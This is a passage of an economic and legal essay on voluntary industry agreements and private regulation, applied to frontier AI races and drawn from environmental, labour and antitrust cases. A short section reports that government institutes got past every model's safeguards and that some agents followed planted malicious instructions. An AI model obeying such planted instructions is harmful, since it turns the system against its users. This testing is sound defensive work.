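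Ball thinks that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He says that developers change their models almost weekly and that algorithms become about 400 per cent more efficient each year, so a capability that is expensive today may cost a tenth as much in about a year. Because nobody yet knows which approach to oversight works best, he wants to try several at once. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices, because any definition of a "frontier model" soon covers old and ordinary ones. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

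In this scheme, the threat of lawsuits replaces the threat of legislation. A developer will join if the protection is worth more to it than certification costs. Few would volunteer if courts would seldom hold developers responsible for what customers do, because the protection would be worth little. If courts would often hold them responsible, developers would join, but people harmed by misuse would lose a claim they might have won.

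Critics of competing regulators fear a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The danger may be greater in frontier AI because there are so few developers that a private regulator could lose much of its income if one large developer left. Ball acknowledges the risk and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the private regulators.

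Private regulators can reduce the government's detailed work, but overseeing them still requires officials who understand the technology. To tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, officials must be able to judge whether certified models are safer. The law also limits how much rule-making a government can hand over.

### What governments can test for themselves

Several governments have begun to build that expertise. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Their staff test whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and how easily a user can get round a model's safeguards.

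In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute reported testing more than 30 models. The models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, although some had become much harder to break. In September 2025 the American centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on these models were far more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

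The centre did not need DeepSeek's help to test its models, because anyone can download them. Testers do need a company's cooperation to examine a private model before release, and in 2025 both institutes relied on voluntary arrangements to get it.

Tests of this kind help a government judge what a model can do, which weakens the case for leaving that judgement to the developer. It learns much less from them about what a safeguard would cost or what the company plans to train next, and for that it still depends largely on what the company is willing to disclose.

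## Why some governments can make binding deals and others cannot

Firms usually have to keep their side of an agreement before the government keeps its own. For example, a chemical company might install new equipment this year in return for a promise that the government won't legislate for ten years. The company can't get its money back once the equipment is running, so it depends on a promise that ministers may later want to break. Economists call this a commitment problem. The government would get more from the company if it could bind itself to its promise, but it often has no way to do so.

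The models of legislative threat mostly assume the problem away, because in them the regulator gives up the law once the firm has made its cut. Without that assumption, a firm signs only if

$$C(q) + b \times E \le p \times C(L)$$

As before, *C(q)* is the cost of the agreement, *C(L)* the cost of the law and *p* the chance of a law if there is no agreement. The new terms are *b*, the chance that the government legislates anyway, and *E*, the extra amount the firm would then have to spend.

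Suppose the law would cost the firm 100 and has an even chance of passing if the firm refuses to sign, so refusing costs it 50 on average. The agreement costs 30, but 10 of that goes on equipment the law would make useless. Only the other 20 counts towards complying with the law, which would therefore cost the firm another 80. If the firm puts *b*, the chance of the law passing after it signs, at 10 per cent, it expects to pay 38 in total and signs. At 40 per cent it expects to pay 62 and refuses, even though the agreement itself costs less than a third as much as the law.

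### Four countries compared

Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, argue that this kind of trust explains why countries differ so much in their use of environmental agreements. Some agreements take the place of a new law, so firms must believe that the government won't legislate if they comply and will if they don't. Other agreements leave the existing law in force and reward firms that go beyond it, for example with simpler permits, so the government needs the authority to relax its own rules.

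| Country | Agreements around 2000 | Usual type |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | More than 100 | Legally binding contracts that replace new regulation and simplify permits |
| Germany | About 90, most of them negotiated | Non-binding pledges by whole industries that replace regulation |
| France | About 20 | Non-binding, often a trial for later regulation |
| United States | One major scheme | Flexibility for individual sites under existing law |

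The United States had about 40 voluntary schemes, but most were public voluntary programmes. Delmas and Terlaak found no American agreement that explicitly replaced regulation for an entire industry.

One explanation is the division of powers in the United States. A German or French cabinet normally has a parliamentary majority, so firms believe it could pass a law if an agreement failed. An American president often faces a Congress led by the other party. The EPA also shares environmental policy with four government departments, and several committees in each house of Congress oversee it. A threat from the agency alone is therefore weak. Its promises of flexibility are also weak, because Congress writes detailed environmental statutes that the agency cannot waive, and a deal may conflict with state law.

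Courts also make American deals less secure. Most US environmental laws allow any citizen to sue officials for failing to do their duty, so a concession to a firm can end in a lawsuit. German citizens, by contrast, can challenge a regulation only if it violates their individual rights. French associations must show a close connection between their purpose and their claim to sue, and Dutch courts can't review whether legislation is constitutional.

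It is less clear whether access for outside groups helps or hurts agreements. American environmental groups have money, staff and legal rights to information, so they can attack an agreement later if officials leave them out of the negotiation. Germany and France mostly kept such groups out, which protected the deals but made the process somewhat less democratic. The Dutch government consulted environmental groups, subsidised some and increasingly relied on them to monitor the agreements, which gave them less reason to go to court.

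### A Dutch covenant and an American programme

The Dutch chemical industry's covenant began with the National Environmental Policy Plan of 1989, which parliament had approved. The plan set long-term targets for reducing pollution, and the government divided these among the sectors of industry. The government then negotiated with the chemical industry over how to meet that sector's share, and both sides signed the result. The covenant had the status of a contract under private law, so the authorities could enforce it in civil court.

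Each participating company had to submit an environmental plan every four years, setting out how it would help meet the sector's targets. If the authorities accepted the plan, the company got more flexible treatment when it applied for permits. At first, a few licensing authorities refused to relax their procedures, even though the national government had agreed to this.

Companies had reason to trust the covenant because Parliament had already endorsed its targets, and a contract that both sides had signed was harder to disown than a minister's announcement. The targets also ran for many years, so a company could plan its investments around them.

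The American programme was the EPA's Project XL, short for "eXcellence and Leadership". A company proposed standards for one of its sites that were stricter than the existing rules. In return, it could choose how to meet them instead of following the methods the rules prescribed.

Congress had not given the EPA authority to grant that relief, so a company that relied on the agency's word couldn't be sure its new permit was lawful, and any citizen who disliked the arrangement could sue the agency. To reduce this risk, the EPA brought local and environmental groups into the negotiations for each site. The talks could then last so long that they cost a company more than the flexibility was worth. Each company also negotiated alone, so if the deal collapsed, it could end up worse off than competitors that had never applied.

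### Does a free hand make promises more believable?

Earlier research on investment had reached the opposite conclusion. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's 1994 work on telecommunications suggested that companies trust governments whose freedom of action is limited, for example by independent courts, because a government without such limits can go back on its word. Delmas and Terlaak argue that negotiated agreements are different, because a regulator needs discretion to make one.

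That explains the threat well but the promise less well. They assume that regulators will not use their discretion against firms that have signed, because firms would otherwise refuse to take part. But the commitment problem is whether firms can rely on that restraint.

Germany shows the difficulty. When industry pledged in 1995 to cut its emissions, the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. The coalition that took office in 1998 introduced one the following year, although manufacturers paid reduced rates. The majority in parliament that had made the threat believable also allowed a new government to change course. (Delmas and Terlaak overstate how united German governments are, since opposition parties have often controlled the upper house.)

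France fits the argument poorly too. They rate its potential for agreements as high and Germany's as medium, yet Germany had more than four times as many. Many French agreements were meant to lead to regulation, so they did not depend on a promise not to regulate. France's highest administrative court ruled that a 1975 contract between the environment ministry and a paper manufacturer was illegal, partly because it restricted the state's authority.

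The stronger lesson comes from the Netherlands, where the government's promise did not depend on one minister's discretion. But four countries are too few to separate the effect of contracts from the effects of a consensual political culture or well-organised industry. American firms, for example, had weak trade associations and faced strict antitrust laws, and talks with paint manufacturers failed in 1994 because the companies were too different to agree on a target.

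### The industry codes of 1933

The United States had once gone much further than the Dutch. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, part of Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" for their own industries, covering matters such as minimum wages, working hours and trading practices. Workers and consumers were supposed to have a say in the drafting, but business associations usually dominated it.

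The president could approve a code if he found that the association was truly representative and did not restrict membership unfairly. He also had to find that the code was not designed to promote a monopoly or crush small firms, as the Supreme Court noted when it reviewed the Act. He could also write a code himself. An approved code applied to the whole industry, including firms that had opposed it, and breaking it was a crime. The government approved more than 500 codes in under two years.

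A firm that raised wages under a code knew that its competitors had to do the same, which no voluntary agreement could guarantee. But the codes also let the larger firms in an industry write criminal law for the smaller ones.

The codes ended with a case against the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn. They had been convicted of breaking New York's live poultry code, among other things by selling an unfit chicken. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corporation v. United States* (1935). It objected that Congress had set almost no standards for what a code should contain, which gave the president nearly unlimited discretion over the economy. It also rejected the argument that trade associations could be given legislative power on the grounds that they knew their own business best, calling such a transfer "utterly inconsistent"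 with the Constitution. Separately, the Court held that the brothers' trade was local and so beyond the reach of Congress, a narrow view of federal power that it soon abandoned.

Congress can now much more easily answer the objection that a statute lacks standards. The statute only has to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Court has accepted very broad ones, such as regulating in the public interest. In June 2026 the justices passed up a chance to change or replace that test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*.

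### What private parties may do under American law

The rule against giving regulatory power to private parties comes mainly from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Unlike the industry codes, which the president had to approve, the wages that coal producers and miners set for their district needed no official's approval. The Court called this arrangement "delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that it violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

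Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices to a public agency, which could accept, reject or change them. In 1940 the Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the private non-delegation doctrine, private bodies may propose but an agency must decide.

The 2025 ruling on the telephone and internet fund shows how little an agency has to do to satisfy the rule. A private company helps run the fund and projects its costs and revenues. If the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for fourteen days, the projections count as approved (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, 2025). A lower court concluded that the company therefore had the final say. The Supreme Court (2025) disagreed, because the commission could revise the figures and had set the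 rules for calculating them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the rule should exist as a separate doctrine.

In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit body to write and enforce safety and anti-doping rules for thoroughbred racing, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, it replied that it had no power to question the policy. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck the arrangement down in 2022. Congress responded by allowing the FTC to change the rules, and three appeals courts have since accepted that part of the law. Courts disagree about whether a private body may also enforce rules.

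Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a private body could enforce the horseracing safety law. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the whole law because the body is "subordinate to" the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court reasoned that the FTC could write rules to control how the body enforces the law and could review penalties afresh. In June 2026 Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, reached the opposite conclusion. Private investigators could search, charge and fine people before any official became involved. In one case they found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a vet's trailer, fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months.

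Duncan contrasted this with the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can take over that body's enforcement, remove its directors or withdraw its recognition. The FTC had no such powers over the racing body. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case.

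Another objection could also apply to the drafting of rules. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone who issues binding federal rules is a federal officer, whom the president, a court or a department head must appoint. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument for the racing body because it was a private association incorporated under Delaware law.

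These rulings bear on the proposals for private AI regulators. An act of Congress requiring AI companies to obey a private regulator that could search and fine them on its own would be open to the Fifth Circuit's objection. Ball's proposal is probably legally safer, because developers would choose whether to join and the private body's main sanction would be to withdraw a certificate.

Informal influence is much harder for the courts to control. Brown (2016), in *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, reported that two lawyers and a scientist at an environmental group drew up the blueprint for the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, a regulation on emissions from power stations. She argued that the doctrine restricts Congress but not agencies that hand over drafting. Her argument is now partly out of date, because in its 2025 ruling the Court applied the doctrine to a task that an agency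 had handed over. But an agency that adopts an outsider's draft as its own still makes the final decision, so it easily passes the test.

### Promises that the next administration can ignore

The US government can still negotiate with companies that agree to be bound, and it can even sign contracts that are expensive to break. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress withdrew those rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages. Congress was still free to change the law, however, and the institutions could claim compensation only because they had contracts, so a company that relies on an informal understanding with an agency has no such claim.

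When officials can't make a contract, or making one would take too long, they tend to offer things they control, such as publicity, advice or a lighter inspection schedule. A later administration can withdraw these just as easily. In 2000 the EPA started Performance Track, which gave sites with good environmental records public recognition and a lower priority for routine inspections. The Obama administration ended it within months of taking office in 2009.

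A regulation gives more protection against a change of administration than a voluntary commitment does, because officials have to go through a formal procedure to repeal it. The Trump administration proposed repealing the Clean Power Plan in October 2017 and did not finish until June 2019. A new administration can abandon a voluntary commitment without any procedure, and without announcing that it has stopped asking companies to comply.

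Governments sometimes protect a policy from the next election by giving it to an independent body, as many have done with interest rates. That has become harder in the United States. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the possibility that the agencies themselves can now be challenged, because Congress created them on the condition that they would be independent. A deal with such an agency is therefore less likely to outlast the president under whom it was made.

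The European Union's code of practice for AI is also voluntary, but a binding law backs it, which gives companies a reason to take it seriously after a change of leadership. An American company's reward might disappear at the next election, so the company tends to offer things that are easy to do or that it would have done anyway. It also has less to fear from breaking its promises when the next administration may not care about them.

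## What changes when the private party is a few competing firms

A government that can keep its promises still needs a partner that can keep its own. When Irish union delegates narrowly approved the 1987 pact, their confederation could sign for all its unions, including those that had voted no. Five rival companies have no such common authority. A majority of them cannot bind one that disagrees, and each may gain customers when another restrains itself. An industry association can sign on its members' behalf, as the European carmakers' association did over carbon dioxide emissions, but it usually has few ways to make them comply.

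American antitrust law also treats unions and companies differently. It largely exempts unions, so workers may agree on the wage they will demand, while competing companies that agree on the price they will charge commit a crime.

### Why small groups organise easily

Olson (2008), in *collective action*, starts from a problem that any group with a common interest faces. A farmer benefits from a tariff on imported crops whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and his dues alone are unlikely to decide whether it passes. In a group of *n* similar members, each gets only 1/*n* of the benefit of its own effort. One of two large firms gets half of what its lobbying brings the industry, which may be enough to make the lobbying worthwhile, while one of a million workers gets only a millionth. When there are only two firms, each also notices what the other does, so they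 have a reason to bargain.

Large groups can organise only with what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Unions have used the closed shop, where a job requires membership, and the picket line. Large unions could not have lasted without some way to discipline their members, so they have usually developed one. A few firms can organise without one, and may then have no way to enforce a promise.

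A group can be easy to organise and still have aims that are bad for everyone else. Olson thought organised groups have strongly antisocial incentives unless they are "encompassing", meaning they cover a large part of society. Suppose a measure would bring a group's members 10 and cost society 100. A union confederation whose members bear half of that cost would lose 50 to gain 10, so it would oppose the measure. A few companies that bear 1 per cent of the cost would lose only 1 for the same gain and would lobby in favour. According to the economics website Econlib, many of the lobbies Olson studied wanted restrictions on competition that gained them less than the rest of society lost.

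Even within a small group, the burden can be very uneven. The member that wants the common benefit most may provide it alone, and the others get it without contributing. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". In an industry facing a new law, the firm with the most to lose may do most of the work of avoiding the law.

### Why part of an industry may sign

Dawson and Segerson's model focuses on free-riding, which the model of a regulator bargaining with a single firm leaves out. The regulator sets a limit on an industry's total emissions and threatens to tax every firm if the industry exceeds it. The firms that sign the agreement share the necessary cuts equally, and the others carry on as before.

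Their simplest example has two identical firms, each of which earns 100 and emits 10 units. The regulator wants total emissions of 16. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units and keep 64 after paying. If both sign the agreement, they make the same cuts without the tax and earn 96 each. But if one firm signs, the other does better by staying out and earning 100. The signatory then has to cut all 4 units and earns 84, still more than the 64 it would keep under the tax. So one firm signs, the other free-rides, and the industry meets the target.

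Both firms are better off than under the tax, but free-riding in this model makes the same reduction more expensive for society. Each extra unit costs more to cut than the last, so one firm spends 16 to cut all 4 units, while two firms cutting 2 each would have spent 8 in total.

A larger example, with invented numbers, shows how many firms sign. Five firms must together bear a cost of 6, or a law will cost each of them 2.5. In the last column, each signatory also loses 1.5 in sales if any rival stays out.

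| Firms that sign | Cost to each signatory | Cost including lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Without the loss of sales, three firms sign and pay 2 each, and the other two pay nothing. None of the three will leave, because the remaining two would have to pay 3 each and would give up, leaving all five firms to face the law. Neither outsider will join, because it would then pay 1.5 instead of nothing. An agreement of four or five firms would not last, because any member could leave and rely on the rest to meet the target. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in general, the only stable agreement that meets the target has the smallest number of signatories who can afford to meet it.

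In this example, it is also stable for no firm to sign, because a firm that signed alone would have to pay 6. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this outcome, since an agreement leaves some of them better off and none worse off. That is plausible if the firms can talk, but each wants to be one of the two that pay nothing, and they may run out of time arguing over which two.

A weaker threat of legislation can mean that more firms have to sign. If firms expected the law to cost them only 1.3 each, four signatories paying 1.5 each would abandon the agreement, so all five firms would have to sign. If they expected the law to cost less than 1.2 each, there would be no agreement. An agreement signed by every firm may therefore reflect a weak threat rather than the industry's enthusiasm.

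Dawson and Segerson assume that signatories keep their word. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, instead have the signatories pay an independent body to monitor them and punish cheating. They find that fewer agreements form, but those that do attract more firms. If monitoring costs each signatory 0.6 in the five-firm example, three signatories would each pay 2.6 and give up, so a fourth has to join. If it costs 1.4, even five signatories would each pay 2.6, so no agreement forms. They also find that such an agreement can be more efficient than a tax only if the private body is much better than the government at detecting violations or can impose heavier penalties.

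### When staying out wins customers

Dawson and Segerson treat the effect of signing on competition as small, because pollution control is usually a minor part of production costs. The result changes if signatories lose sales to rivals that stay out. In the last column of the table, only an agreement of all five firms survives. No firm leaves, because each knows that the other four would then abandon the agreement rather than lose 3 each, which is more than the law would cost them.

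Requiring every firm to agree gives each one a veto. Suppose one of the five has friends in the legislature and expects the law to cost it only 1. It will refuse to pay 1.2, and the agreement will fail. If the other four didn't stand to lose sales, they could have gone ahead without it.

Brau and Carraro (2010), in *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, work out this interaction for an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Signing brings benefits such as shared know-how or lighter regulation, and a share *β* of them also reaches firms that do not sign. If *β* is 1, outsiders get everything that signatories get and no firm signs, unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry as in Dawson and Segerson's model. If *β* is lower, signing can give a firm an advantage over its rivals, but only if enough others sign too. A signatory has lower production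 costs than an outsider when

$$K > \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}$$

Here *K* is the number of signatories, and *δ* is the cost of taking part as a fraction of the benefit that one firm's effort brings to each signatory. Suppose *δ* is 0.8. If half the benefits reach outsiders, two signatories are enough. If 80 per cent do, *K* has to be more than 4, so an industry of five needs all its members. If 90 per cent do, *K* has to be more than 8, and five firms will never sign. In practice the number is somewhat higher, because signatories also pay for the clean-up itself.

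Once enough firms have signed, the rest want to join, but no firm wants to go first. A minimum participation rule, under which an agreement takes effect only if a stated number of firms sign, removes the risk of going first. Brau and Carraro cite a count of 122 international environmental treaties, all but two of which had such a rule, but they knew of no agreement with firms that had one. Governments can also lower *β* by reserving benefits for signatories. Britain, for example, cut its climate change levy by 80 per cent for firms that joined its energy agreements.

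This advantage gives signatories a reason to keep others out. If every firm signs, they all have the same lower costs and none has an advantage over the others, so each would prefer an agreement that excludes some of its rivals. Brau and Carraro therefore recommend letting any firm join. They mention a French packaging-waste scheme that reserved some advantages for its original members until the European Commission's competition department stopped it from doing so.

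### How a common obligation can raise profits

Firms in an oligopoly may even earn more if the government requires all signatories to do more than they would choose to. In Brau and Carraro's model, each firm's effort also lowers its rivals' costs, for example by spreading know-how or making regulation less likely. Because no firm wants to help its rivals, each does too little. A common minimum makes them all do more, and their profits rise if the savings exceed the cost of the extra effort.

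Brau and Carraro's introduction compares this to a cartel's level of production. The comparison is misleading, because a cartel raises profits by producing less, whereas the firms in their result produce more and consumers benefit. But an obligation that limits output would work like a cartel. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. When they compete, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If a safety rule limits each to 3 units, the price rises by 50%, to 6, and each earns 18. Both firms still gain from the rule if complying with it costs each of them 1.

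An industry's support for a strict common rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule serves the public. The rule may correct a real problem, spare companies from having to compete, or do both.

### Antitrust and cooperation on safety

American courts treat an agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its effects. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes a Supreme Court warning that fear of criminal punishment can deter businesses from useful conduct close to the legal line.

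A concern for safety does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Official encouragement does not exempt an agreement either. Oil companies that bought up surplus petrol in the 1930s to support its price argued that government officials had known and approved. The Court held in 1940 that such approval did not make them immune, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity.

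AI companies that share a method for blocking misuse of their models probably face little legal risk. If they agree to delay their next models by six months, the agreement looks much more like a limit on output, even if their motive is safety. The legal risk is therefore greatest for promises that would slow the race to release new models.

Brookings suggests a statement for AI like the one the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department issued for cybersecurity in 2014. The agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks (2025)* likewise argues that frontier AI companies should coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

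A statement of this kind would help with research and warnings, but it would not bind the courts or stop private parties from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. In December 2024 the same two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

An act of Congress would give firmer protection, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Companies may also lobby for such a law together. Without one, each company is safest making its own promise to the government. But separate promises lack the condition that the five-firm example depends on, which is that no firm has to act unless all of them do.

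### When being first matters

A firm that signs an agreement may lose some sales in the pollution models, but in a race it may lose the whole prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to that team's safety level. All the teams have the same level of "enmity", *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

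If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. A team gains more from cutting corners when it minds losing more, and with more teams it gives up less by taking risks, because it is less likely to win anyway. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *μ* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
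|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that danger in their model is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams usually increases the danger. It reduces the danger when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

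The teams in this model cannot make agreements. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let them do so. Two companies race for a prize, and cutting corners makes a company *s* times as fast but exposes it to a risk *p* of losing everything. In a short race, their interests conflict when

$$1 - \frac{1}{s} < p < 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

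If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, this range runs from 33 to 78 per cent. Within the range, the companies would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because companies copy whoever is doing well. Above the range, caution spreads without help. Below it, the companies do better on average by taking the risk, so punishing all risk-taking makes them worse off.

A regulator might not know which range applies, so Han and colleagues propose letting companies pledge to be careful and sanctioning only those that break the pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, like a minimum participation rule for two. In their simulations, this led to more safety than punishment alone when interests conflicted, and it did not suppress risk-taking where the companies gained from taking risks.

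The result offers the public limited reassurance. The "collective" benefit counts only the racing companies' earnings, so a risk that is worth taking in the model could still be terrible for everyone else. Slowing the offender down as a sanction also requires somebody with the power to slow down a leading AI company.

### Newer models of the race

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government involvement.

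In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, and a firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. If the leading firm moves above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β*. The outcome depends on *λ*, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

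- **Only racing lasts** if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).
- **Racing and pacing can both last** if *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*.
- **Pacing can last, and an all-out race cannot,** if *λ* is higher still.

With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the dividing lines for *λ* are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set *λ* at 0.9, so either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival certain to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That 1.5 per cent difference is enough to make the leader race, although both firms would gain if both held back. In this middle range, a government could help just by convincing each firm that the other will hold back, without threatening a law.

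Secrecy makes this harder, because if a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, the rival can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing then usually fails once the delay passes a certain length. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but their teams choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can respond to each other over time, which is more realistic for an agreement meant to last years. Such firms need information to deter cheating.

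*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the paper's model, three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Each gains by arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

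Gan attributes about two-thirds of that difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to the companies ignoring the harm they do to one another. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Extra safety work does not replace a slower pace. If every company used a quarter of its computing power for safety but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent.

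These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that companies are racing this hard, but it does show why a promise by one of them achieves little if they are.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several rivals that build products on it. Competition generally makes those rivals invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so an agreement to pursue their joint interest could make their products less safe. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. These results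 probably differ from those of the race models because customers can avoid a product that produces toxic or false answers, but can't avoid a catastrophe by choosing another supplier.

Customers also have to know which products are safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) models users who can pay for reports on whether a developer is careful. In the model, developers become careful only if the reports are accurate enough and neither the reports nor the safety work costs too much. Such reports are little help with AI systems that a company uses only internally, since there are no customers to refuse them.

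These arguments are theoretical, and experiments have only begun to add to them. *Humans Are More Diverse (2026)* compares how people and language models play a repeated race for a prize of 100, in which unsafe development earns more in every round but builds up risk. The language models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. The results are weak evidence of what a company would do, because neither group faced shareholders or regulators.

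### How to tell these situations apart

The models make different predictions about what an observer should see, depending on who is on the other side of the agreement.

| | Union confederation | Firms sharing a cost | Firms in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signing** | One signature, often after an internal vote | Some firms sign and others stay out | All the leading rivals sign, or none do |
| **Stringency** | As much as leaders can persuade members to accept | Signatories do more than an equal share | Costly promises only if they cover every rival |
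| **Monitoring** | Leaders watch their own members | Signatories pay for checks if enough firms join | Rivals need to see unreleased models |
| **Defection** | Members revolt or strike locally | The rest carry on unless too few remain | The rest soon follow |

Full participation is the least informative of these signs. Every firm might sign because the threat of a law is weak, because acting while a rival stays out would put any of them at a disadvantage, or because the agreement requires nothing they were not already doing. Separating these explanations requires knowing what each firm did before it signed and what the others did after one of them broke its promise. If a firm abandons a costly safeguard and its rivals keep theirs, the race models are probably exaggerating the pressure. If the rivals drop theirs within months and cite the competition, the models are much more plausible. If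 nobody reacts at all, the promise probably never mattered much.

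## How European industry agreements turned out

In July 1998 Europe's carmakers promised, through their association, to cut carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from their new cars. About ten large rivals shared a single target, and each could hope that the others would make most of the cuts. Plastics and paper producers also made promises in 2000, while transport firms tried and failed to agree on a standard freight container. These industries had different structures and faced different threats, so comparing them gives some idea of whether the structure or the threat mattered more.

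### What the carmakers promised

The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, 25 per cent less than the 1995 average of 186.5 grams. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which owned Peugeot and Citroën.

The carmakers had first offered a cut of 9.5 per cent, in 1997. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, rejected it as "business as usual". National environment ministers wanted an average of 120 grams, and carmakers feared that the European Parliament would ask for 90. In February 1998 the Commission showed the companies what a law might contain, including sales bans and fines for models that burned too much fuel. It also told them it would not accept more than 140 grams. Three weeks later ACEA proposed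 140 grams.

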